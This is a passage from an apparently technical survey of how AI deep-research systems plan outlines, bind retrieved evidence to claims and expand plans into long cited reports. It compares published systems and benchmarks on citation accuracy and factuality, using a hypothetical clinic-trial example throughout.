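To test whether revising the outline helps, Li and colleagues took runs in which the planner had outlined in three rounds, and used the same method to write a report from each round's outline. On DeepResearchGym, a set of 100 questions based on real searches, the score for support rose from 95.9 to 97.3 to 98.3. This score is a judge model's rating of how well a report uses and cites evidence, not the percentage of claims that sources support. On DeepResearch Bench, the overall quality score rose from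 48.2 to 49.3 to 49.6.

Only 21.0% of runs on DeepResearch Bench and 25.3% on DeepResearchGym had three rounds, so the comparison leaves out most of the tasks. More than 70% of runs on each benchmark stopped after one or two rounds, even though the instructions called for at least three updates. The planner may have continued mainly where its early outlines had obvious gaps, in which case a third round would help less on other tasks. The later outlines also drew on more searching, so some of the gain may come from the extra evidence rather than from better organisation.

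Ratings of the outlines themselves suggest that most of the benefit comes early. On DeepResearchGym, a judge model's score for how well the outline identified its sources rose from 51.2 to 71.2 in the second round, but only to 73.6 in the third.

### Deciding when to stop

Systems that keep revising need a way to decide when the outline is finished. *AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a report from only the main headings, then reads the draft, adds subsections where the treatment is thin, and drafts those too. With a large model, this approach scored 50.7 on DeepResearch Bench's quality measure, compared with 49.9 for completing a detailed outline before writing. The comparison did not include citation accuracy.

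The team wanted a small model to learn this process from a larger one, but the larger model often kept expanding the report indefinitely or stopped at an arbitrary point. The team therefore made the larger model expand too far, scored every intermediate draft, and taught the small model to stop where the score had been highest. In a separate test, they forced the trained model to add subsections a fixed number of times, from 0 to 15. Quality rose at first and levelled off after about nine expansions.

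*ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) can do more than add to an outline. It can expand a broad section into subsections, contract overlapping subsections into fewer, or revise a section's headings and evidence without changing the structure. Expansion and revision trigger new searches, while contraction rearranges existing evidence.

ScaffoldAgent chooses which section to work on by giving each one a priority:

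priority = −*u* + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *u* is the average score of earlier changes to the section, *n* is the number of times the system has worked on it, and *N* is the total for all sections. The constant *c* sets how strongly the system favours neglected sections. The system therefore works on sections where past changes scored badly or that it has rarely visited.

After each change, a model writes a trial draft of the affected part. The system then averages three scores to decide how useful the change was:

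retrieval = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × novelty

structure = 0.4 × coherence + 0.2 × balance − 0.4 × redundancy

writing = 0.4 × support + 0.4 × coverage − 0.2 × repetition

Relevance and novelty describe the newly found documents. Support estimates how well the stored evidence backs the claims in the trial draft, and coverage is how fully the draft deals with the section's subject. The process ends when recent changes have brought little improvement, or after 20 rounds.

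Yang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and the tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They also tried a version that could only expand.

| Version | Report quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.3 | 62.2% |
| No contraction | 44.7 | 57.8% |
| No revision | 43.1 | 58.1% |
| Expansion only | 41.7 | 59.3% |
| No retrieval score | 45.4 | 55.7% |
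| No structure score | 44.2 | 58.4% |
| No writing score | 43.6 | 50.8% |

Contraction and revision both improved the reports. Without either, the outline in some runs kept growing until the system used up its budget. The effect of the two operations on citations is less clear. Citation accuracy fell by 3 to 4.5 points in all three versions with fewer operations, but it fell least when both were missing. Differences of about a point between these versions may be due to chance.

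More control over the outline does not guarantee more accurate citations. Even the full system's citation accuracy was modest. WebWeaver's was higher on the same model, at 88.4%, although its reports scored lower on quality (43.5) and contained fewer supported citations (39 per task against 51). With the smaller Qwen3-32B, ScaffoldAgent had the higher citation accuracy.

### Why weak arguments can keep supported citations

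Removing revision lowered report quality more than any other single change, but citation accuracy fell by only about four points. Yang and colleagues explain that the system had retrieved evidence to fit its claims, so the evidence still supported them even where the claims together made a poor argument.

Suppose an early outline of the clinic report includes the heading "How extra nurses shortened waits", and the search later shows that the nurses arrived after the trial had ended. If the heading isn't revised, the writing model might state that the clinics hired more nurses, citing a staffing report, and then that waiting times fell by 14%, citing the trial. Both citations would pass a check because each source supports its sentence. But the heading and the order of the sentences would still suggest that the nurses caused the fall, a claim that appears in neither source and that the dates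 rule out.

A citation check can catch an unsupported connection between facts when the report states it outright, as in STORM's sentence about Lahaina, but not when the report only implies it. A judge that reads the whole report is more likely to notice an implied connection, which may be why the quality score fell further.

Citation accuracy fell most when Yang and colleagues removed the writing score, the only one that compares drafted claims with the evidence. In tests with Qwen3-32B, raising the weight given to support within that score from 0.4 to 0.9 increased citation accuracy from 54.3% to 62.9%, but lowered report quality from 44.7 to 41.3 and the number of supported citations per task from 30.4 to 23.5.

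## Tying each analytical point to its evidence

WebWeaver's outline puts record identifiers beside headings, as in "Changes in waiting times (E17)". That heading would fit whether waits rose or fell. An analytical outline instead states the finding, such as "Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled 12-clinic trial (E17)". That statement is specific enough for a person or a program to check against record E17 before the system writes any prose.

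In *ANALYSISBANK*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this planning at the analytical rather than the structural level. Structural planning settles which topics a report covers, but the model then tends to fill each section with routine analysis, such as describing a trend or calculating a standard ratio, whatever the data contain. Their system, which writes reports on companies and financial markets, picks out notable patterns in the data, looks up how expert analysts handled similar ones, and writes a separate finding on each pattern before composing the report.

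In a test on company earnings calls, a judge model rated 23.8% of the full system's claims as insights that go beyond a careful reading of the source. When the composing model received the call transcript but no findings, the share fell to 13.0%. When it received only the findings, the share rose to 25.1%, but the proportion of correct numbers fell from 97.2% to 94.1%. Writing the findings first seems to produce much of the analysis, but the model still needs the transcript to get the figures right.

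An outline can also record where evidence is missing. *ViDR* marks claims and subtopics with too little evidence as gaps and targets them in later searches. If any gaps remain, it prompts the writing model to be cautious instead of filling them. In the manuscript-drafting system of *Paper Pilot* (2026), the outline specifies whether each claim will rest on the user's own material, published literature, inference or a placeholder. The system rejects an outline that introduces a result or comparison without support in the material.

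### Facts, comparisons and inferences

Labeling inferences helps because a citation supports some kinds of points more fully than others. Suppose record E22 contains the second clinic trial, the controlled one that found a 3% fall.

| Type of point | Example | What the citations can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Restated fact | Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled 12-clinic trial (E17) | The whole statement |
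| Comparison | The uncontrolled trial found a larger fall (14%) than the controlled trial (3%) (E17, E22) | The whole statement, but only if the reader consults both sources |
| Inference | Most of the 14% fall probably had causes other than the intervention (E17, E22) | The two figures, but not the step from them to the conclusion |

A restated fact can include simple arithmetic, such as the 14%. A comparison needs both records because neither trial report mentions the other. The inference also assumes that the two trials tested similar changes in similar clinics, a premise that appears in neither record. If one trial added nurses and the other only sent patients text reminders, both citations would still be correct, but the conclusion would no longer follow.

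*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, makes the same distinction in its checking prompt. The judge may combine several sources to support a claim but may not infer missing premises. The comparison would therefore pass, while the inference would count as partially supported at most.

Careful analysts use their wording to show when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In an example that Yang and colleagues took from an expert report, JPMorgan's investment-banking fees had fallen by 47%. Another commentator had expected a fall of more than 50%, and the rival bank Citi had reported one of 64%. The analyst concluded that JPMorgan "may have" taken market share from its competitors. The hedge is needed because sources can support all three figures, but the figures only show a gain relative to Citi, not whether JPMorgan gained relative to the whole market.

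A sentence from their own system, which they present as a representative insight, is weaker. It cites a company's operating cash flow of $347 million, only 31.5% of a competitor's $1.1 billion, as a sign of lower efficiency. The retrieved expert advice was to relate each company's cash flow to its valuation, but the sentence gives neither valuation, an omission that checking the numbers would not catch. If the company were worth a tenth as much as its competitor, the same figures would make it the more efficient one.

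Inferences also seem to be wrong more often. Human reviewers checked samples of the system's claims against the source data. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the data contradicted 8 of 28 novel claims (28.6%), compared with 23 of all 150 claims (15.3%). With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 3 of 32 (9.4%) and 7 of 150 (4.7%). The rate for novel claims was about twice the overall rate with both models, though the samples are very small. It is also hard to say which claims are novel. In a related exercise, two people sorting claims into novel and other agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

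### How citation scores treat each type

Scoring each cited page separately, as DeepResearch Bench does, penalises comparisons even when every citation is correct. *ReportBench* (2025) also pairs a statement with each of its web addresses. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The comparison of the two trials would receive two zeros because each page supports only part of it.

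*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) treats comparisons more fairly. It counts a sentence as supported if its sources, together with those cited in nearby sentences, support everything in it. For precision, a citation has to support only one of the sentence's claims. The comparison would pass both tests.

Inferences without citations can go unchecked. ReportBench excludes analysis and interpretation from its check for uncited factual claims. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, treats an author's own findings, like common knowledge, as claims that need no citation. These rules are reasonable for human authors, who don't cite their own conclusions, but they create an incentive for an automated system to cite individual facts and leave the reasoning uncited, even though readers need sources most when checking the reasoning.

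### Choosing the passages first

The idea of fixing the evidence before writing predates deep research systems. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a method for answering questions and summarizing sets of documents in three steps:

1. A model copies relevant passages from the documents, some shorter than a sentence. A program searches the documents for each passage and discards any it cannot find.
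2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group of passages and the sentences already written.

The passages in each group automatically become the sentence's citation, so the model never has to find a source for something it has already written.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared this with a method called ALCE, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used an early version of Google's Gemini. For the human evaluation, they chose a variant that plans and writes the sentences in a single response.

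| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, passages chosen first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answers, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summaries, passages chosen first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summaries, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

Choosing passages first cut checking time by about 40% for answers and by half for summaries, because readers had far less to search. For answers, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for whole documents.

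Support improved for answers but declined for summaries. Part of the decline may come from the stricter test, since a short passage is less likely than a whole document to contain a stray detail. About 42% of the 109 sentences the judges rejected were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited passage or an adjacent one. The writing model could pick up such details because it received whole documents with the chosen passages highlighted.

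The writing model in the third step also needs some context. When Slobodkin and colleagues withheld the earlier sentences, about 30% of the 113 sentences they examined connected less well to the preceding text. Most of the difference was in references such as "it" or "the company".

This method's plan consists of groups of passages and doesn't state what each sentence will claim. If a group contained the results of both clinic trials, the writing model could compare them, draw an inference from them, or wrongly attribute the whole 14% fall to the intervention. Nobody could check the claim until the model had written the sentence.

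### Planning with questions

In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) describe a model that plans its answer as a list of questions, one for each sentence, and then writes the answer. In one version, the model makes up the questions. In the other, a separate program first lists questions that each retrieved passage can answer, and the model copies its plan from those lists, so every question in the plan can be traced to a passage.

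Researchers trained versions of the same model with and without plans, and with and without citations, on questions that each came with ten passages. To measure faithfulness, they used another model to estimate the share of sentences in the answers that followed from the passages.

| Type of plan | Faithfulness without citations | Faithfulness with citations |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 87.20% | 86.73% |
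| Questions made up by the model | 87.88% | 88.05% |
| Questions copied from the lists | 87.92% | 88.01% |

Learning to cite slightly improved faithfulness in the models that planned and slightly reduced it in the model that didn't. This may be because a plan settles the content in advance, leaving the model less to do when it adds citations. But every change is under half a percentage point, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

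The human ratings give stronger evidence for planning. Judges found that the cited passages fully supported 46.9% of sentences from the model without a plan, 49.4% from the model with made-up questions and 58.3% from the model with copied questions. On two sets of questions from outside the training data, the model with made-up questions reached 88.1%, compared with 76.5% for the ChatGPT of early 2023. But it scored lower than ChatGPT on giving the expected answers, with 17.3 against 24.4 on an automatic measure averaged over three datasets.

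Fierro and colleagues also tried attaching the citations to the planned questions instead of the finished sentences. The cited passages answered slightly more of the questions (93.7%, up from 92.3%) but, according to an automatic check, supported far fewer of the sentences (61.5%, down from 74.2%). The clinic example shows how this can happen. Record E17 answers the question "How much did waits fall?", but it doesn't support the sentence "The intervention cut waits by 14%". An analytical point states the claim in the plan, whereas a question leaves it open until the model writes the sentence.

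### VeriTrace's writing pipeline

*VeriTrace* plans with claims. While it searches, the system maintains a graph of the concepts it is studying, the links between them and its findings on each. A reading model must back every finding with a quotation of 200 to 500 characters, and the system drops findings without one. Each record in the evidence store contains six items:

- a reference number
- the quotation
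- a summary of the finding
- the criterion it meets, meaning the specific thing the search was supposed to find out
- the page's address
- the search task that produced it

The model that checks and corrects findings before storage appears only in the published prompts. In the main description, records enter the store without further processing by a model.

Three kinds of model call then turn the graph and the store into a report. Each has access to a narrower part of the evidence than the one before, but only the last has access to the quotations.

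| Stage | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Outline planner | The graph and its findings; the reference numbers and criteria of the records available for each concept | A list of sections, each linked to certain concepts |
| Section planner | The findings on its section's concepts; the reference numbers and criteria of their records; earlier sections' plans, without citations | Insights, each consisting of a claim, two to five reference numbers and sometimes a suggested format, such as a table |
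| Section writer | The insights; the quotations for the reference numbers bound to them; the end of the text written so far, without citations | Finished prose with citations |

The outline planner drops any section with too few records. Section planners work one after another, so each can skip insights already planned for an earlier section. The section writer normally receives the last 15,000 characters of the report so far, which helps it continue smoothly. The system removes the citations from that text so that the writer cannot reuse them.

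Two safeguards protect the citations. The first limits which records the section writer receives, since a model is less likely to cite a record that isn't in its input. The second is a program that runs after each section and deletes any reference number that isn't in the section's plan. The published prompts again differ from the description, because they give the writer all the records for the section, not only those bound to an insight. The first safeguard may therefore be looser in practice.

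In one published run, the system answered a question about how the world's wealthiest governments invest. It collected 594 records and produced 52 insights in eight sections. For an insight about a pause in Norway's decisions to exclude companies from its sovereign wealth fund, the section planner chose reference 64. That reference wasn't in the section's evidence, so the system removed it before the writer received the plan.

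The run also includes a citation that leads back to its source. The finished report states that the Norwegian fund's guidelines allow it to exclude companies that earn more than 30% of their revenue from mining thermal coal, and it cites those guidelines. Restated facts like this are the easiest type to trace. Even so, the planning model had concluded at the end of the search that the fund's exclusion criteria were qualitative, with no numerical threshold. The finished report was apparently based on the stored evidence rather than this conclusion, but a planner that reads findings without their quotations could carry such a mistake into an insight.

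Both safeguards have limits. When the program deletes an invalid reference number, it leaves the sentence, so an unsupported claim can stay in the report without a citation, and measures of citation accuracy then ignore it. All records from one page also share a reference number, so the 594 records had only 103 numbers between them. The program can therefore confirm that the plan included a page, but not that the writer used the right quotation from it. Neither safeguard tests whether the quotation supports the sentence, which helps explain why VeriTrace's citation accuracy is below 75% even though it has both.

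No experiment in the paper measures how much binding contributes. The ablations remove parts of the research process, such as the graph's links or the feedback that guides the next search, but every version keeps the same writing pipeline. They therefore cannot show whether assigning records to insights leads to better citations than assigning them to, say, headings.

An ablation of ViDR comes closer. When the model wrote the whole report in one pass from all the evidence, a judge model's ratings fell from 4.03 to 3.68 out of 5 for verifiability and from 4.15 to 3.98 for informativeness. But this version removed two things at once, the section-by-section drafting and the selection of evidence for each section. Like WebWeaver's comparison of full and selective evidence, the ablation supports assigning records to sections but doesn't show whether assigning them to individual points helps further.

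### Records that fit the topic but not the claim

The strongest argument for binding is that a checker can compare a specific claim with specific records. The checking times that Slobodkin and colleagues measured suggest that this saves much work. But the planner that binds the records is also a model, and it can choose a record that concerns the same subject as the claim without supporting it.

VeriTrace's section planner can make this error because its list of records shows only reference numbers and criteria. Suppose record E17 has the criterion "measured changes in waiting times". The entry would look the same whether waits had risen or fallen, and it wouldn't mention that the trial had no control group. The planner also reads the findings, but if the finding on this trial doesn't mention the missing control group either, the planner could bind E17 to the claim "The intervention cut waits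 by 14%". Both safeguards would accept the citation because E17 belongs to the section and appears in its plan. The section writer might detect the problem when it reads the quotation, but neither safeguard requires it to correct the claim.

Requiring at least two references per insight may add to the problem. The rule encourages the planner to combine sources, which suits comparisons and inferences, but a restated fact often needs only one source. The planner must still find a second page, and for the clinic trial it might add a staffing report that has no information on waiting times. The writer doesn't have to cite every reference in the plan, but if it cites the staffing report, that citation will fail a test that checks each page separately.

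One remedy would be to show the planner the quotations. The published run has 594 of them, each at most 500 characters long, so they total less than 300,000 characters. Divided evenly among eight sections, that is about 37,000 characters per section, or somewhat more where sections share evidence. Current models can read that much, though the extra text might distract them from the findings. No published test compares planning with and without the quotations.

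Narrower claims would also make a poor match between claim and evidence easier to see. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes another system that writes from an evidence-linked outline. The system's writing prompt forbids combining unrelated claims in one sentence under a single citation. If the clinic report put the fall in waits and the hiring of nurses in one sentence with one citation, a reader could easily assume the source covered both.

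A plan can also state how each record bears on the claim. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that stores conclusions drawn from several research papers. Each conclusion consists of an interpretation, the conditions and studies it covers, and the facts it rests on. The system marks every fact as supporting, opposing or limiting the interpretation, and rejects a conclusion if any of its citations doesn't lead to a stored fact.

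In the clinic example, this format would list the 14% fall in waits as supporting the claim that the intervention works, and the missing control group as limiting that claim. The 3% fall in the controlled trial would also support that claim, but it would oppose the claim that the intervention cuts waits by 14%. A model would still assign these labels and could get them wrong, but a reviewer could see and dispute each one. A bare reference to E17 shows only that the planner considered the record relevant.

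## Expanding short points into long prose

A writing model has to turn a list of bare headings or short points, such as "Waits fell 14% in an uncontrolled 12-clinic trial (E17)", into pages of prose. On DeepResearch Bench, WebWeaver's reports were on average 5.3 times as long as its outlines (26,100 tokens against 4,900). On DeepResearchGym the ratio was about 7. Both figures understate the expansion because the outlines also contain record identifiers. One heading in the published Parkinson's example lists ten.

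The added words can come from the evidence, from restating the outline, or from the model's memory. In the clinic example, the two waiting times and the eight weeks come from record E17. The model might restate the outline by adding that waits fell "by about a seventh", which is correct but tells the reader nothing new. It might also add from memory that long waits lead some patients to go home without seeing a doctor. That may well be true, but E17 doesn't support it, and next to a citation of the trial it would look like one of the trial's findings.

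The less evidence a model can see, the more it has to restate or remember. WebWeaver's records were 2.6 times as long as the report, so a model that can read them is still condensing. A model with only the outline would have to find about four-fifths of the report elsewhere. Some of that would be headings and transitions, but these are a small part of most reports.

Experiments with models that have since been replaced suggest that models tend to add unsupported information when a source gives them too little to work with. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, found that some models made more unsupported statements about short passages than about long ones, often by adding information that the passage lacked. In the summarising test of *HALoGEN* (2025), most of the unsupported statements by the more capable models came from mishandling the source rather than from outside facts. Both results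 could be explained simply if models' errors come mostly from misreading when there is plenty of text to condense and from adding information when there is too little. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that small and older models also made unsupported additions when asked for detail that a source could not supply.

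### Faulty expansions of the clinic point

The correct sentence about the clinics includes the two waiting times, the fall between them, the period and the lack of a control group. The table shows four ways a writing model could get it wrong.

| Error | Faulty text | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Over 8 weeks, waiting times at the 12 clinics fell by 14%, from 50 to 43 minutes (E17). | The missing control group is gone |
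| Causal claim | The intervention reduced waiting times at the 12 clinics by 14% (E17). | The source reports a fall but gives no basis for saying what caused it |
| Wider scope | Clinics can expect waiting times to fall by about 14% within 8 weeks (E17). | A result from 12 clinics has become a prediction about clinics in general |
| Stretched citation | Waiting times at the 12 clinics fell by 14%. Patients also missed fewer appointments (E17). | The second sentence came from memory, but the citation seems to cover both |

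A checker who tests only whether the source supports each sentence would reject the causal claim and the wider scope, but would accept the sentence with the dropped condition, because the source supports everything left in it. To find that error, the checker would also have to look for omissions.

Whether the stretched citation passes the test depends on where the model puts it. E17 fails at the end of the second sentence because the trial report doesn't mention appointments. It would pass if placed after the first sentence, but the sentence about appointments would then have no citation, so it wouldn't count toward citation accuracy.

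### What the writing model can see

Systems differ in how much of their evidence reaches the writing model. For each possible input, the table shows its size, based on WebWeaver's averages, and whether a model could find the fall from 50 to 43 minutes in it.

| Input | Size in tokens | Are the two waiting times there? |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 4,900 | No |
| Summaries of all sources | 15,000 | Only if the trial's summary kept them |
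| Records for one writing step | About 2,700 | Yes, if the outline lists E17 for that step |
| All records | 67,000 | Yes, among the records from 112 pages |

The figure of 2,700 tokens per step assumes that the records divide evenly among WebWeaver's roughly 25 writing steps. Steps that share records receive more. Even 2,700 tokens is well over twice the roughly 1,050 that the model writes per step. But the summaries are shorter than the finished report, so a model given only the summaries would still need to expand them.

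*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model summarises each source and another writes the report from all the summaries, without access to the documents. Before any checking, the cited sources supported 60.9% of the claims in Wyvern's reports, and 84.3% of the claims in paragraphs with at least one citation. These figures imply that about 28% of the claims were in paragraphs without citations. Some of those paragraphs may have been introductions or conclusions, but additions from memory are also easiest to miss in paragraphs that cite nothing. The experiment did not compare summaries with fuller evidence, so it cannot show how much the summaries contributed. The writing model, DeepSeek-V3, has also since been replaced.

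### WebWeaver's writer

WebWeaver's writing model works through the outline one section at a time:

1. It picks the next section and retrieves the records that the planner listed for it.
2. It reviews the earlier sections and the retrieved records, selects the strongest evidence and decides how to arrange it.
3. It writes the section with citations.
4. The system clears the section's records from the model's input and leaves a placeholder.

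The reasoning in the second step is brief. The model produced about 33,700 tokens per task, and 26,100 of them were the report. That leaves about 300 tokens per step for reasoning and retrieval commands.

Clearing the records is meant to stop material for one section from affecting another. If the record of the controlled clinic trial (E22) were still in the model's input when it moved on to the uncontrolled one (E17), it might wrongly say that E17 had a control group.

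But the model gets more input than the four steps suggest. The published instructions include summaries of all the sources, for the model to rely on wherever the outline lists no record. They also call for an article "as detailed as possible", which encourages length even when the records contain too little to fill it.

Li and colleagues' comparison of selective and full evidence tests this design. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4 and wrote in several steps. Citation accuracy was 86.7% with all the evidence and 92.1% with section-by-section retrieval, which reduced the share of claim-page pairs that failed by about two-fifths. (An earlier version of the paper reported 93.4% instead of 92.1%.) The overall quality score rose from 46.0 to 50.5.

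The selective version's reports were longer, so it did not achieve this by writing less. The 5.4-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the selective version's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over three runs.

The experiment is good evidence that a writing model cites more accurately when it is given only relevant records. But citation accuracy doesn't cover uncited claims, so the result doesn't show whether the selective version also added fewer claims from memory. The experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4, which has since been replaced. Newer models may cope better with 67,000 tokens of evidence, which would shrink the advantage of selecting records.

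### Writing sections in sequence or in parallel

WebWeaver writes its sections in sequence, so the model can read the earlier ones. STORM, Wyvern and some other systems write all the sections in parallel, which is faster. Li and colleagues argue that writing sections separately makes content and style inconsistent, but they did not test the two approaches against each other.

In the clinic report, if the system writes the sections on waiting times and staffing in parallel, both may introduce the trial from the beginning, and only one may mention the missing control group. A model writing the sections in sequence can avoid the repetition by referring back to the first account. But if that account says the intervention cut waits, the model may build on that claim in the staffing section as if it were established. Retrieving E17 again would give the model a chance to catch the mistake.

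In a small blind comparison of Wyvern and WebThinker, more reviewers preferred the structure of WebThinker's reports. Their main criticisms of Wyvern's reports were that they repeated content across sections and were too long. Wyvern has a later step that fills gaps and improves coherence, but it examines each section separately, so it can't easily detect content repeated in other sections.

The experiment with RAPID comes closest to testing accuracy. RAPID's articles were less accurate without a plan for the order of their sections. This supports writing sections in sequence, but the difference was under four points and the model, GPT-4o, is old.

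### Stopping at a sketch, a check or full retrieval

Jiang, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *FrankenReport*, measured how much a section gains from additional evidence. Their system is a modified version of STORM that can stop work on each section at any of three points. It begins with one search based on the user's request, from which it derives a short description of each section. It can then produce three drafts:

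- **Sketch:** The model writes the section from memory, guided by the description.
- **Verify:** The system runs one round of searches based on the sketch, and the model revises the text using the results.
- **Expand:** The system carries out STORM's full research process for the section, with repeated questions and searches, and the model writes from what it finds.

The first search influences the descriptions, so the sketch does not come purely from memory. But the model has no evidence for the details of the section.

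Jiang and colleagues produced all three drafts for about 17,000 sections on 1,000 topics. To measure factuality, a program randomly selected up to ten claims from each section and searched the web for evidence on them. Other models rated the writing.

| Average per section | Sketch | Verify | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 393 | 454 | 1,063 |
| Factuality (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
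| Informativeness | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Organisation (1 to 5) | 4.66 | 4.69 | 4.90 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.31 | 4.48 |

Sections written after full retrieval were 2.7 times as long as the sketches (1,063 tokens against 393), and a smaller share of their claims were false or unconfirmed (25% against 40%). Longer text therefore need not have a higher error rate if the evidence grows with it. But if both drafts make claims at the same rate per token, the longer section still contains about 1.7 times as many false or unconfirmed claims.

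One round of checking barely improved factuality. The sketch may have fixed the section's claims before the search, which then found support for them rather than better ones. Coherence fell slightly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to loosely relevant evidence disrupting a fluent draft.

A draft's accuracy is also hard to judge from its text alone. A model trained to predict the benefit of full retrieval from the sketch predicted gains in organisation well (a correlation of 0.87 with the actual gains) but gains in factuality poorly (0.28). Untidy structure is visible in the text, but a false date looks much like a correct one. A system that uses such predictions to decide which sketches need full retrieval could therefore leave a well-organised but inaccurate sketch in the report.

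In a separate study, 100 people rated the drafts without citations. They gave the fully researched version the top score most often, although they preferred the sketch for some sections.

All the factuality figures come from Llama 3.1 70B. Jiang and colleagues repeated the other measurements with GPT-4.1. Informativeness again rose most with full retrieval, and coherence fell from an almost perfect 4.93 in the sketches to 4.74. Both models have since been replaced. A current model would probably write more accurate sketches, so the gap in factuality might be smaller today.

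### Writing from a fixed list of claims

When a draft contains an error, it can be hard to tell whether the search, the notes or the writing caused it. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, isolated the writing. They gave models a list of short, self-contained claims and told them to write a biography or a long answer that included every claim and nothing else. A program then divided the finished text into claims and compared them with the list:

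precision = claims in the text that are on the list ÷ all claims in the text

recall = claims on the list that are in the text ÷ all claims on the list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These measures compare the text with the list of claims, so they differ from citation precision and recall. If the list mentioned the lack of a control group, leaving that out of the text would lower recall. A causal claim, a wider scope or an added sentence would lower precision.

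GPT-4o did best of the existing models, with an average F1 of 90.5%. But only 27.9% of its texts included every claim on the list and added no others. For the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 16.3%.

| Task | Average claims on the list | F1 | Perfect texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanations | 12.5 | 93.9% | 47.3% |
| Answers about history | 19.2 | 96.1% | 37.3% |
| Biographies | 50.5 | 91.9% | 7.7% |

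Each added claim is another chance for error. If a model handled each claim correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, 78% of texts with 12 claims would have no errors, but only 36% of those with 50 claims would. A 26,000-token report contains far more than 50 claims, so some errors are almost certain even with a very reliable writing model.

He and colleagues also tested what happens when the list contradicts the model's memory. They took biographies of well-known people and swapped the names, so one request described Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. F1 fell from 94.0% to 74.6% for GPT-4o and from 93.4% to 45.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% because it consistently refused to write the false biographies.

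Refusing to call Wilde a physicist is sensible, so the test makes the problem look worse than it is. The conflict is more realistic when a source is newer than the model's training data. If a record gives this year's waiting times and the training data contains last year's, the model could put the old figure in the report and cite the new record for it.

Training can reduce these errors. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on examples of text that stuck to a list of claims. They then removed some claims from the lists and trained the model to prefer the text that matched the list it had received. The model's average F1 rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, and its share of perfect texts rose from 3.7% to 28.0%, about the same as GPT-4o's.

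The trained model was also tested in a system that resembles two-stage drafting, on the task of naming people with a given occupation who were born in a given place. A large model drafted an answer, checked its own claims and kept those that passed, and another model wrote the final answer from them. With the same large model doing the preparation, factual precision was 65.9% when the untrained Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answer and 86.0% when the trained version did. Changing only the writing model therefore raised precision by about 20 points, even though both versions were supposed to use only the verified claims.

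A model can get a perfect score on the test by joining the claims end to end, but a judge model rated such texts 2.0 out of 5 for following the instructions, compared with 3.9 for the trained model's prose. Readable text needs connections between claims, and in adding them a writing model can introduce a cause or a comparison that the list doesn't contain.

All the models in this study have since been replaced, so its error rates are probably higher than those of current models. But the test was also easier than writing a report. The lists were extracted from finished answers and already contained the content those answers needed, so the models did not have to fill five pages from one page of notes.

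### Longer texts and repeated rewriting

Long texts may cause errors even when the evidence is adequate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three explanations for why longer answers tend to be less accurate:

- An early error leads to later ones.
- The model has to keep track of more and more preceding text.
- The model uses up the facts it knows best and turns to ones it is less sure of.

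The study tested these explanations on biographies written by GPT-4o, which has since been replaced. Each explanation would call for a different remedy in two-stage drafting. Giving the model new records for every section should help with the shortage of reliable facts, as FrankenReport's longer but more accurate sections suggest. Clearing old records limits how much text the model must keep track of. Neither step would stop an error in an early section from spreading to later ones.

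A model can also become less faithful to a source towards the end of a text. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of documents, and a faithfulness score for the last part of the summaries fell below 0.6. Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle but recovered towards the end, so the decline doesn't seem to be inherent to summaries. Writing in short steps might prevent it, since the model starts each section with new evidence. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and current systems may not show the same decline.

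Evidence from stronger models comes from editing rather than expansion. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents such as accounts, recipes and subtitles, drawn from 52 professional fields. A model made a change and then reversed it, for instance by splitting a ledger into a file for each type of expense and then merging the files. A perfect model would restore the original document. After 20 such edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, all since replaced) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

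The 25% figure does not apply directly to report writing. Laban and colleagues excluded tasks that only add text, because a model could reverse them by deleting the addition. A two-stage system also converts its material only a few times, and the best three models had lost only 3% to 6% after two edits. Newer models are likely to do better, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

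The way the documents deteriorated may be more relevant than the amount. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points, rather than from a steady build-up of small ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. If report writers fail in the same way, checking a few sentences could easily miss the damage, as could only confirming that every outline point is present.

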